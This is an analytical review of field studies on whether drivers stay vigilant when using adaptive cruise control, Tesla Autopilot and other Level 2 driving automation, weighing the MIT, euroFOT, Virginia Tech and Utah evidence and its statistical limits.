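Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2022 that automatic emergency braking works less well at night. The motoring organisation AAA later found that night-time braking for pedestrians had improved by 2025 but still varied widely between models.

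For example, suppose 80 of the 100 hazards come by day and 20 at night. The driver misses 0.5% by day and 3% at night, which is still one miss in total. The AEB could handle 60% of hazards by day but only 10% at night, or half of them overall.

| | Hazards | Driver's misses | Share the AEB catches | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Night | 20 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.54 |
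| Total | 100 | 1.0 | 30% | 0.70 |

A system that can handle half of all hazards catches only 30% of those the driver misses, because most of the misses happen in the dark, where it works less well. The driver's misses now need to rise by only about 43% to cancel the benefit. If the AEB handled 40% of hazards by day and 90% at night, it would still handle 50% overall, but it would catch 70% of the driver's misses and leave 0.3 harms. Similarly, Strigini and colleagues noted that X-ray software that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it were much worse at most of the others. A test that reports only the share of hazards a system can handle does not measure *c*.

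How often the driver and the AEB fail together depends on the kind of error. Fog and darkness can affect both a driver's eyes and a car's camera. Looking down at a phone on a clear afternoon doesn't affect the camera, so AEB should be most useful against distraction. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that people perform the same once they have the aid. If drivers check their phones more because they trust the AEB, the added misses are the kind it is best able to catch.

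Pairing one machine with another does not remove the problem. Toyota proposed that Guardian should also act as a redundant check on driverless systems, which Pratt called the "belt-and-suspenders" approach. If Guardian and Chauffeur share most of their perception software, they will probably fail to recognise the same objects. The check should work better on a system from another company, which Toyota also intended to allow. But even separate development does not make failures independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that researchers have had to abandon the assumption of independence for different versions of the same software. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood explains that failures coincide because some operating conditions are harder for every component.

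One advantage of a human supervisor is that people and machines tend to find different things difficult. The Level 2 system in the Chinese court case could not recognise a stationary obstacle, but an attentive driver would normally see a stopped car from far away, so *q* could be very low for failures of that kind. This advantage lasts only while the driver is watching the road, because a driver reading a message will miss obvious hazards as well as difficult ones.

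## The view that drivers adapt and partial automation already helps

Real drivers do more than watch the system. They can switch it off before a difficult junction and on again afterwards, and over months they may learn where it works badly. Optimists think this keeps most drivers ready to act, so a person can be the backup without the results Bainbridge feared.

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is the best-known academic case for this view. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT recorded Tesla owners and concluded that they remained functionally vigilant. Tesla reports fewer crashes per mile when its system is on. Other manufacturers emphasise comfort. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) note that Volvo's manual describes adaptive cruise control (ACC) and Pilot Assist as mainly for more relaxed driving on long motorway trips.

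This view can hold even if drivers are less attentive than when they drive by hand, as long as the system improves safety more than the lost attention reduces it.

### Longer gaps

The best-supported benefit of partial automation is a longer following distance. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second will stop short of the first only if its driver starts braking within the time gap between them. Almost no one can react within half a second, even when attentive. A driver 1.7 seconds behind can glance at a mirror for half a second, take another second to react and still stop in time. Longer gaps can therefore compensate for some inattention, even without the automatic braking that adaptive cruise control (ACC) provides.

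NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report* (2005) describes an early test of this on public roads. General Motors led the project, and University of Michigan researchers lent Buicks to 96 people, who used them as their own cars for three or four weeks and drove 137,000 miles. The cars had no assistance in the first week, then adaptive cruise control (ACC) and a forward collision warning. In heavy motorway traffic, gaps of less than one second, the shortest setting ACC offered, were a third as common with ACC on as in manual driving. Drivers also stayed behind each vehicle about twice as long and overtook about half as often, so they changed lanes less. When they came up fast behind a slower car and passed it, they pulled out from further back, probably because they knew ACC would slow the car if they waited.

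A larger European trial, euroFOT, had similar results. *Final Report* (Kessler, Etemad and colleagues, 2012) compared three months of driving without ACC and collision warning with three months in which 174 car drivers and 53 truck drivers could use both. The table shows the changes on motorways when the systems were in use.

| Measure | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time gap | +16% | +5% |
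| Gaps under half a second | −73% | −54% |
| Harsh braking | −67% | −37% |
| Incidents detected from the vehicle's movements | more than −80% | −36% |
| Incidents judged from video | more than −30%, not significant | −14%, not significant |

The result in the video row is the closest measure of actual danger because people reviewed each event, but it is also the least certain. Software that looks for abrupt movements will find fewer when ACC smooths the driving, even if the driving is no safer.

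The gains came from sustained assistance, not from the warnings. In *Behavioral Changes and User Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein analysed 100 of the cars and found that harsh braking fell only while ACC was active, with no such effect when ACC was off and the warning was on. This counts against the view that only a machine backup can help, since with ACC the driver is the backup.

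A drawback of longer gaps is that other drivers move into them. In the Michigan test, this happened most in dense traffic. ACC drivers closed in on the car ahead about as often as manual drivers did in dense traffic, but far less often in sparse traffic.

The effect on crashes is also likely to be smaller than these percentages suggest. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking* (2014) describes how the euroFOT researchers estimated it. Car drivers had the system on for 51% of their motorway driving, and the surrogate measures improved by 32% to 82%. Multiplying the two gives a potential fall of 16% to 42% in rear-end crashes, which is only 2.2% to 5.8% of all motorway accidents because most are of other kinds. The calculation assumes that crashes fall in proportion to events such as harsh braking. The trial's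 researchers could not check this because the 100 cars that Benmimoun and colleagues studied had fewer than four accidents.

### Choosing when to switch it on

Supporters of the optimistic view also argue that drivers use these systems selectively. *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving* (2021), by Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT, studied fourteen people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways, for about a month. Gershon had expected them to turn the system on when it became available and off when they left the motorway. Instead, they switched control between themselves and the system an average of 9.98 times per drive, according to Dalgaard's *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). They did this because they preferred to drive for a while, not because they were reacting to danger. Gershon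 called this "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system".

Yang, McKerral and colleagues, in *Takeover Context Matters*, looked at why drivers take over from Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers planned many of the takeovers, such as those for an exit or slow traffic. They made others in response to something unwanted the system had done.

These findings weaken the comparison with a control-room operator, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit was for continuous monitoring. On an hour's drive, ten evenly spaced changes of control would leave no stretch of monitoring longer than about six minutes. But a driver who takes over for a planned exit has had time to prepare, so frequent planned takeovers don't show that the driver would notice an unexpected failure. Fourteen people are also too few to represent drivers in general.

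Selective use can improve safety, but it can also make a system look much better than it is. Suppose half of a driver's miles are on easy roads and half are on hard ones. In manual driving, the crash rate is 1 per million miles on easy roads and 4 on hard roads, or 2.5 overall. A system cuts the rate on easy roads to 0.8 but would raise it to 6 on hard ones.

| How the driver uses the system | Easy miles | Hard miles | Overall |
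|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| On easy roads only | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Everywhere | 0.8 | 6 | 3.4 |

The selective driver's good choices make a dangerous system slightly helpful. But an analyst who compared that driver's miles with the system on and off would find rates of 0.8 and 4, an apparent fall of 80% when the true fall is 4%.

The euroFOT data show a similar pattern. Cars averaged 116 km/h on motorways with the system active and 101 km/h without it. But Kessler and colleagues found that average speed over the whole period in which drivers had the system was within 0.4% of what it had been before. The difference arose because drivers switched ACC on where traffic was already moving well, not because ACC made them drive faster. The researchers compared driving in similar conditions where they could, but they could not reliably measure how heavy the traffic was, so easier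 traffic may explain part of the fall in harsh braking. The Michigan result on short gaps is less open to this objection because that study compared ACC with manual driving in heavy traffic.

### Learning from its mistakes

A system that makes frequent, visible mistakes may keep its driver suspicious. The Tesla owners in the MIT study met 8,682 "tricky situations" in about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, or about one every 13 miles, based on the figures in Rei's summary, *MIT Study*.

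The Michigan test gives some direct evidence that drivers learn. At first, they often used ACC on ordinary streets, where it sometimes had to brake as hard as it could. Over three weeks, they used it there about a quarter less, and the rate of maximum braking on those streets fell by three quarters. The engineers deliberately made the ACC slow to reach full braking, which, according to NHTSA's report, discouraged drivers from depending on it. The ACC also did not brake for stopped vehicles, so drivers had to respond to those themselves. In six cases, an alert sounded for a vehicle that really was stationary in the car's path, and each time the driver braked within half a second. The sample is small, but a complacent driver would probably have taken longer.

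European drivers used ACC more as they gained experience, spending 31% more travel time with it on in the last months than in the first, although their confidence in it fell. This fits the idea that people can find a system useful without trusting it completely.

The objection is that drivers have fewer problems to learn from as systems improve. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a problem more than twice a day if one occurred every 13 miles, but only about once a year if one occurred every 10,000 miles. Drivers may also learn to watch for the wrong problems. If a car often loses track of faded lane markings, its driver learns to watch for faded markings, not for a lorry stopped across the road.

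Reagan and colleagues found that drivers can become less careful with experience. They lent Volvos with Pilot Assist to three groups, 29 people in all, for four weeks each. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to handle a phone or other object, or to take both hands off the wheel, in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group did these things often from the start. It drove after two software updates, one of which had made the steering cut out less often. That update alone does not explain the third group's behaviour, because the second group also had it and started out more careful. The researchers had also recruited the third group by different criteria, and its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits.

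IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports similar evidence from a survey of about 600 Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla owners who regularly used partial automation. These owners had the most opportunity to learn its limits, yet many still treated their cars as self-driving. Visible mistakes can teach caution, as they seem to have done in Michigan, but it would be unwise to rely on them as systems improve.

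### Relief from routine control

The argument about fatigue has the least evidence behind it. Holding a steady speed and position for hours takes effort, and a driver spared that effort might be more alert at the end of a long trip. But automated control can be boring, as Wiener and Curry noted about cockpits, and a bored driver may become sleepy. In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) studied people driving a Tesla with and without Autopilot, and raised the concern that giving up control lowers arousal and so reduces engagement with driving.

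In the European trial, ACC with collision warning did not change the amount of drowsy driving, according to euroFOT's *SP6 D6.4 Final results* (2012). *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023) found that the effect of Level 2 systems on fatigue depends on what they are compared with. Compared strictly with manual driving, automation did not seem to cause as much fatigue as online videos of sleeping drivers suggest. A video cannot show whether the same person would have fallen asleep in an ordinary car, where the result might have been worse. This weakens the claim that automation makes drivers tired, but does not show that it prevents fatigue.

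Drivers may also use the saved effort for something else, such as looking at a phone. In normal driving, car drivers in the European trial were three times as likely to do visual side tasks, such as reading a map, when using ACC with collision warning. There was no such difference during incidents, which suggests that drivers stopped these tasks when traffic became demanding. Brake lights ahead give drivers a cue to look up, but they have no such cue if the system fails without warning on a quiet road.

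Studies in the United States have produced conflicting results. The Michigan researchers found no significant difference in side tasks between ACC and manual driving. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, which followed 120 drivers, found that they did side tasks, but it found no relation between those tasks and use of the features. Reagan and colleagues, who studied smaller groups, found more distraction with Pilot Assist than in manual driving.

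### What the view predicts

If the optimistic view is right, drivers should respond in time to events that a Level 2 system cannot handle, including those that develop without warning. They should also respond at least as well after months of use as in the first weeks, because they will have learned where to expect trouble. The general view predicts that drivers will fail to respond in time and will respond worse after months of use.

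The optimistic view also predicts that sustained assistance will prevent crashes beyond those that emergency intervention prevents. The success of automatic emergency braking (AEB) is also consistent with the view that safety depends on whether the driver or the system is the backup, so comparing cars with AEB to cars with no assistance cannot decide between the two views. A better test compares cars that have only AEB with cars that also have adaptive cruise control (ACC) or lane centering. Cicchino's comparison of this kind for ACC was consistent with a benefit, a harm or no effect. UMTRI (2022), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, found no evidence that cars with Super Cruise had a different crash risk from similar cars with other assistance features, but its data were limited.

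Drivers could adapt well to partial automation without crashing less often. They might use their longer gaps to look away for longer, and end up about as safe as before. In that case people would be adjusting, as the optimists say, but partial automation would not yet be making driving safer.

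## Do drivers still respond in time? Evidence from recorded driving

Cameras in cars driven by ordinary people can show whether drivers respond in time when a Level 2 system cannot handle a situation. Two American studies used them, one focused on Tesla owners and one on people who borrowed cars of five makes.

### The MIT Autopilot study

Fridman's group at MIT began filming drivers soon after Tesla released Autopilot, its Level 2 system. The group's paper, *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, describes the wider project, which covered Tesla Model S and Model X cars as well as Volvos, Range Rovers and Cadillacs. Cameras recorded the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead, while other equipment logged the car's position, movements and internal signals. Some people took part for a month and others for more than a year.

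The Tesla drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot switched off and the driver took over. Many disengagements are routine, such as those before a motorway exit, so annotators looked for those involving a "tricky situation", a challenging scenario that could in theory have led to a crash. They judged whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. Several people labelled each situation until they agreed.

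Slightly under half of the disengagements qualified as tricky situations. The abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* gives a total of 8,729 and Rei's summary gives 8,682, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. The percentages below come from Rei, and the counts are based on the lower total.

| How the driver responded | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated the situation and prevented it | 90.6% | 7,866 |
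| Responded rapidly once it arose | 4.5% | 391 |
| Other | 4.9% | 425 |
| Responded late or missed it | 0% | 0 |

The abstract describes the drivers as functionally vigilant in every case. A participant who commented under Rei's summary described how they anticipated problems. They had learned that Autopilot coped badly when the car came over the crest of a hill, and on motorways they watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

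That is good evidence against the strictest version of the general view, that supervising a machine inevitably leaves people unready to act. If it did, some of these drivers should have been visibly late during thousands of takeovers. Fridman said in *Elon Musk*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Tesla's chief executive, that the result went against what many would predict from the literature on vigilance.

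### How much can zero late responses prove?

Finding no late responses does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each response has a probability *p* of being late, and the responses are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* responses is late is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The highest rate compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which a study of this size would have a 5% chance of finding no late responses. For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*, which is 1 in 2,900 for about 8,700 situations. The drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, so the limit is equivalent to one late response per 37,500 miles on Autopilot.

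Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* gives Tesla's figure for the third quarter of 2018, one accident or crash-like event per 3.34 million Autopilot miles, and a national figure of one crash per 436,000 miles. The two rates cover different events on different roads, so comparing them is not a fair test of safety, but both show how rare crashes are. The MIT data cannot rule out late responses that are about 12 times as frequent as crashes nationally, or 89 times as frequent as Tesla's reported events.

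A late response does not always end in a crash, since the driver may still stop in time or the other car may move out of the way. If one late response in 100 ended in a crash, the upper limit would mean one such crash per 3.75 million miles, close to Tesla's own figure. If one in ten did, it would mean one per 375,000 miles, slightly worse than the national rate even before counting other kinds of crashes. The study did not measure how often late responses led to crashes, so its result is compatible with Autopilot being safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

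The recordings also contained no crashes, but this is weak evidence because a group of drivers crashing at the national rate would have had about a 77% chance of driving 112,500 miles without one. To show with the same confidence that late responses happen less than once per 436,000 miles, researchers would need about 1.3 million Autopilot miles without a late response.

The calculation also overstates the strength of the study's evidence because it treats the situations as independent. One careless driver might account for most of the late responses in a population, and recording thousands of situations with only careful drivers would not reveal this. In that case, the number of drivers matters more than the number of situations. For example, if none of 20 drivers was ever late, about 14% of owners could still be sometimes late.

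Most of the situations also did not test whether drivers notice a sudden failure, which is what worries Bainbridge and Norman, because the drivers could anticipate the trouble. Only about 391 situations clearly required a rapid response to something that had already begun. None of those responses was late, but with so few situations the true rate of late responses could be as high as 1 in 130, which may still be impressive but is far less reassuring than 1 in 2,900.

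### The hazards that nobody noticed

The researchers sampled moments when drivers took over. The sample would therefore include drivers who noticed a hazard late and then braked, but it would miss drivers who never noticed the hazard, unless something else made them take over at the same moment.

The 3/*n* limit applies only to hazards that ended in a takeover, because the annotators labelled only disengagements. A car on Autopilot might drift towards a lorry in the next lane while its driver reads a message. If the lorry moves away and Autopilot recovers its position while the driver keeps reading, there is no disengagement to label. If this had happened 100 times in the recorded driving, drivers would have missed about 1.1% of all tricky situations, but the published result would still have been zero misses.

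Researchers could build a better sample by searching the forward video for hazards, whether or not the driver took over, and then checking what the driver did. This would take more work, because they would have to search all 112,500 Autopilot miles instead of short clips around each disengagement.

The labels were also subjective. Annotators judged timing by watching each event, and a response that ended safely may look timely in hindsight. If they recognised only half of the late responses, the upper limit would double to about 1 in 1,450. The study also has no equivalent measure for manual driving, because a person who is already driving cannot take over, so we cannot tell whether the same drivers would have been more alert without Autopilot.

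An experiment can avoid the sampling problem by presenting a signal at a chosen time. Biondi and colleagues did this on real roads and found that drivers responded more slowly to a signal at the edge of their vision when using Tesla's Autopilot than when driving manually. This suggests that they paid somewhat less attention with Autopilot on. But the signal had no bearing on safety, and a driver may reasonably give it less priority than a car braking ahead.

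### Who took part

The study's strongest critics focused on its drivers. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, Edward Niedermeyer pointed out that the project recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Some of the forums were strongly pro-Tesla, and many owners held Tesla shares. Niedermeyer thought such people would be inclined to drive especially well for a study that might vindicate the product. The short-term participants, who drove MIT's cars, had passed criminal and driving record checks and received more training than an ordinary buyer.

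Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised NHTSA, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticized its small sample. Fridman himself told Musk that the drivers were "just a small subset" of Autopilot users. He also said that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned a Tesla or its stock. This addresses concerns about financial interest, but not about who volunteered for the study.

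Self-selection is a more serious problem than drivers behaving differently because they are being recorded. The participant who commented under Rei's summary remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1% of the time, and NHTSA's report on Level 2 driving cites earlier research in which people adapted to recording equipment in less than an hour. But the studies still leave out drivers who would have refused a camera, and people who plan to sleep or watch films at the wheel are unlikely to volunteer.

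The MIT researchers raised several of these points. According to The Drive, they noted that Tesla owners were unusually comfortable with technology and that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers. They also accepted that problems might emerge over longer periods and that their labels and measure of vigilance might be poor guides to safety. Some publicity was less careful. Rei called the results "conclusive", but the claim on the MIT study page, quoted in the forum thread *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*, was only that drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance".

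The researchers suggested that drivers stayed vigilant because they had learned where Autopilot failed, and because it failed often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. If so, drivers of a more reliable system might be less vigilant. Fewer than a quarter of the cars in the study had even the second generation of Tesla's hardware. The Drive quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users and that the problem was "more one of complacency, like we get too used to it".

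Niedermeyer also compared the study with the federal investigation of a crash in which Joshua Brown's Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry turning across its path. Investigators found that the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would operate contributed to the crash. The MIT researchers thought that letting drivers try the system in unsuitable places might help them learn its weaknesses. Both could be right, since most drivers may learn from harmless mistakes while a few make their first serious mistake at high speed. A sample of 112,500 miles would probably include many harmless mistakes but no serious ones.

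### Responses to takeover requests

NHTSA's study dealt better with the problem of enthusiastic owners. Sheldon Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute lent ten cars to 120 people around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo each made two of the cars. The drivers were 25 to 54 years old, half of them women, and received training meant to resemble what a dealer would give a buyer. They had volunteered to be recorded, but most had no particular reason to defend the make of car they were lent.

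Drivers in the study covered 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both automated steering and speed control on. The cars sometimes issued a request to intervene, an alert for the driver to put their hands back on the wheel or steer. The researchers sampled 449 of these requests. In 118 cases the driver's hands were off the wheel, and the average reaction time was 0.94 seconds, within the range the researchers expected from earlier test-track research.

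In some cases, drivers took much longer than average to respond or did not intervene at all. After watching the recordings, the researchers concluded that these drivers were deliberately testing the system. Many were explaining it to a passenger. All were looking ahead in clear weather, and traffic was generally flowing freely. Russell and colleagues thought this experimenting might be beneficial. It is different from failing to notice an alert, but a driver who ignores an alert and sees nothing bad happen may be slower to respond to the next one.

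The study also included a separate set of drives lasting more than two hours, and their results were similar to those of the main study. This matters because Bainbridge's argument is about long periods of monitoring. Over the four weeks, drivers came to trust the speed control more, while their trust in the steering changed little. Some reported that the steering had not worked as they expected. The researchers thought drivers had learned the speed control's limits and so used it more effectively, as the optimistic view would predict.

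These responses still don't show that drivers can deal with a silent failure, because the Virginia Tech researchers measured how quickly people responded to an alert that told them something was needed. In the takeovers covered by the MIT study, drivers usually had to recognise the problem without help.

The researchers found 71 safety-critical events in the Virginia Tech recordings (five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes), and none occurred alongside a request to intervene. The requests mainly concerned the driver's hands, not the traffic, so a quick reaction to one is only indirect evidence of how the driver would respond to a car cutting in.

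In the only crash with both features on, the driver mistakenly tried to enter a lane reserved for buses and hit its access gate at low speed. The driver was still supervising the car. They were not distracted, had at least one hand on the wheel, and had overridden the automation by braking before the impact.

Russell and colleagues found no statistical relationship between the rate of safety-critical events and whether the features were on. This is mildly reassuring, but the study could have detected only a large effect. If the events had occurred at the same rate in all driving, there would have been about 23 with both features on and 14 in driving above 40 mph with neither on. With so few events, one rate would have to be about twice the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Automation could have raised the rate by half, or cut it by a third, without producing a clear result.

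Drivers used the features less in heavy traffic, in rain and away from interstate highways, so this selective use could also have hidden some added risk from the automation. But the recordings are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people quickly become unable to respond when a Level 2 system is on.

### Newer systems

The cars in both studies are now old. Tesla has since replaced Autopilot with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also turns at junctions, handles traffic lights and changes lanes by itself. In the 2019 interview, Musk dismissed Fridman's question about vigilance because he expected that, probably by the following year, the system would be so good that human intervention would make it less safe, but Tesla still classifies Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2.

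Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data compiled to support European approval, reports on 513 million lane changes made in North America with the system on. The car's driver-monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and 0.6% followed a request for the driver to look at the road. Tesla presents these figures as a sign that drivers were highly attentive.

The percentages are low, but 2.5% of 513 million is nearly 13 million lane changes. The percentages also depend on how strict the monitor is. A monitor that tolerates long glances away will issue fewer warnings than one that reacts after a second, even if the drivers behave identically. This matters because Tesla is using these figures to support a request that European regulators let the car begin such manoeuvres even when it has detected an inattentive driver.

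Tesla also reports that drivers using the system on motorways had 67% fewer fatigue events than people driving Teslas manually with active safety features. This bears on whether automation relieves tired drivers or makes them sleepy. However, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not adjust for time of day, which strongly affects sleepiness. If people tend to drive manually late at night, manual driving will show more fatigue even if the system has no effect.

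In European test cars, more than 90% of drivers looked at the mirrors, the side window or the car's screen at least once before the car crossed a lane line. These were engineering vehicles, and people who test a system for work have more reason to watch it than commuters do.

None of these measures shows how quickly drivers respond. A driver can look at the road, pass the monitor's checks and still fail to act, as some of the Volvo employees did on the test track. Tesla's figures suggest that most drivers using its newer system are not obviously inattentive when it changes lanes, but they do not show how many would take over in time if the system started to move into another car.

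Better systems also make drivers' responses harder to measure. The MIT researchers could collect about 8,700 tricky situations from 112,500 miles of driving because Autopilot had difficulty so often. If a newer system had difficulty once every 1,000 miles, collecting as many would take 8.7 million miles of recordings.

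## Where drivers look and what they do while the car steers

Hazards are rare, so it is hard to catch drivers missing one. Researchers can far more easily record where drivers look, what their hands are doing and, with electrodes on the scalp, how their brains respond. Most such studies on real roads have found that people pay less attention to driving when the car both steers and controls its speed. The size of the drop depends heavily on the comparison, and few of the studies show whether these drivers also respond worse.

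### Eyes

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, compared drivers' glances before and after they switched Autopilot off in 290 non-critical situations on motorways. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer and made fewer glances that help with driving. They looked down or at the centre screen more than anywhere else off the road. According to ScienceAlert, 22% of these glances lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% in manual driving.

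Comparing the same driver on the same trip removes many other differences, but drivers usually take over for a reason. A driver about to leave the motorway has to check the mirrors and has little time for the screen, so the minutes after a takeover are probably harder than ordinary manual driving. That may account for some of the difference between 22% and 4%.

The same researchers also tested whether drivers become less attentive the longer Autopilot has been on. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, they recorded 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic. The owners glanced down and at the centre screen more often immediately after turning Autopilot on, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. By Bainbridge's argument, vigilance should fade more slowly, over perhaps half an hour of monitoring. These owners seem to have decided at once that they could look elsewhere. Drivers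 can take the traffic into account when they decide to look away, but they may not notice their vigilance fading.

Two smaller studies also found longer glances away from the road when automation was on. Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. According to *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022), both their single glances away from the road and their longest total spells with their eyes off it were longer with automation on. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble et al., 2021) used recordings of 19 drivers in Virginia, who also looked away for longer when automation was on than when it was available but off.

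*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers looked away for up to 40 seconds when the car gave no attention reminders, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at motorway speed.

### Hands and side tasks

Dunn and colleagues, working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, compared recordings of people who owned cars with partial automation and people who were new to it. The owners did more side tasks with the systems on, but the new users did not. According to Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, this contrast suggested that drivers are cautious while they learn what a system can do, then become more willing to divert their attention once they are used to it. But unlike the new users, the owners had also chosen and paid for their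 cars, so experience may not be the only cause.

Ian Reagan's group at IIHS and MIT followed the same people over time in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Ten people drove a Volvo with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering. Ten others drove a Range Rover with ACC alone. IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo video, recoded all of it, and dropped the Range Rover results because they had not gone through the same checks.

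IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), as corrected, reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Reagan and colleagues' later analysis of the same ten drivers, however, gives 17 as the odds ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 88. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 0.6% of the time in manual driving.

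That later analysis is the month-long study of 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. The table shows the percentage of time they spent each fortnight on side tasks that use the hands and eyes, such as eating or holding a phone.

| Group | Manual | ACC alone | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.1 → 16.8 | 7.6 → 9.8 | 5.7 → 18.8 |
| Second | 12.8 → 9.6 | 14.7 → 16.3 | 7.4 → 24.7 |
| Third | 15.2 → 18.7 | 18.7 → 17.9 | 31.8 → 33.7 |

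In the first fortnight, the first two groups did fewer side tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but in the second fortnight they did more. ACC alone had less effect, which fits the idea that steering keeps a driver involved. But in the second fortnight, the second group's odds of doing a side task were twice as high with ACC as in manual driving.

Some of these percentages are based on very little driving. The second group's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. The third group's figures are more reliable because those drivers used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours. They spent about a third of that time on side tasks, mostly involving a phone or the car's controls. But they were manipulating a phone for less than 1% of it, and a person can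 hold a phone while watching the road.

*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) found no relation between whether Autopilot drivers had their hands on the wheel and how much they looked at the road. Drivers tended either to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time or to keep them off it most of the time.

### Choosing the right comparison

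All these studies compare automated driving with manual driving, but drivers usually choose which to do. To test how much that choice matters, Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah lent Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks to 30 commuters who had never used such a system. On one randomly chosen day each week, they told the drivers not to use the automation. The researchers could then compare automated driving with manual driving on those days, and with manual driving on days when drivers could have used the system but chose not to.

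The researchers coded 297 hours of motorway video. To avoid bias, coders first watched with painter's tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on.

Drivers did more side tasks, including texting, with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But neither the total number of side tasks nor the amount of texting was significantly higher than on days when they had to drive manually. Listening to the radio, which few people would call dangerous, was the only side task that was clearly more common with automation in both comparisons.

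This is probably because drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. When they chose to drive manually, they were more often in difficult conditions, where people tend to put their phones down anyway. Noble and colleagues compared automated driving with this kind of manual driving, and the Volvo drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist, so both studies may exaggerate the effect of automation.

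The Utah drivers handled their phones more with each week of the study, whether the automation was on or off. They may have been getting used to the car or to the cameras. The first and third Volvo groups also did more side tasks while driving manually as the month went on. A rise over time is therefore weak evidence of complacency about automation unless it is clearly steeper with the system on, as it was for the first two Volvo groups.

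One of the Utah results does suggest that drivers supervised less closely. The cars issued more attention warnings as the weeks passed, although drivers also learn to time such reminders. Some drivers almost never got a warning, while others got more than one a minute and treated them as a nuisance.

### Mental state

A driver can face the road and still be thinking about something else. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020, *Driver's arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation*) looked for signs of this in 48 drivers on real motorways, measuring brain activity, heart rate and performance on a reaction-time task. In related work, McDonnell and colleagues (2021) found no effect of Level 2 automation on brain activity, and Lohani and colleagues (2021) found none on heart rate. These drivers were new to the technology, so its novelty might have kept them alert.

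The 2023 study was designed to find out. Before and after their weeks of commuting, the 30 drivers did the same test on two motorways, with and without automation. A device on the forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button in response. The idea is that someone who is busy with the road has less attention to spare for the buzzer. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

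| Road | Manual, before | Automation, before | Manual, after | Automation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, straight and busy | 431 | 476 | 419 | 439 |
| I-80, winding through mountains | 435 | 483 | 434 | 479 |

Drivers responded more slowly with automation on. Strayer and colleagues took this to mean that drivers were paying more attention to driving, since supervising an unfamiliar machine takes effort. After several weeks, the slowdown on the straight road had shrunk from 45 to 20 milliseconds, which Strayer and colleagues interpreted as a loss of attention. The slowdown on the winding road hardly changed.

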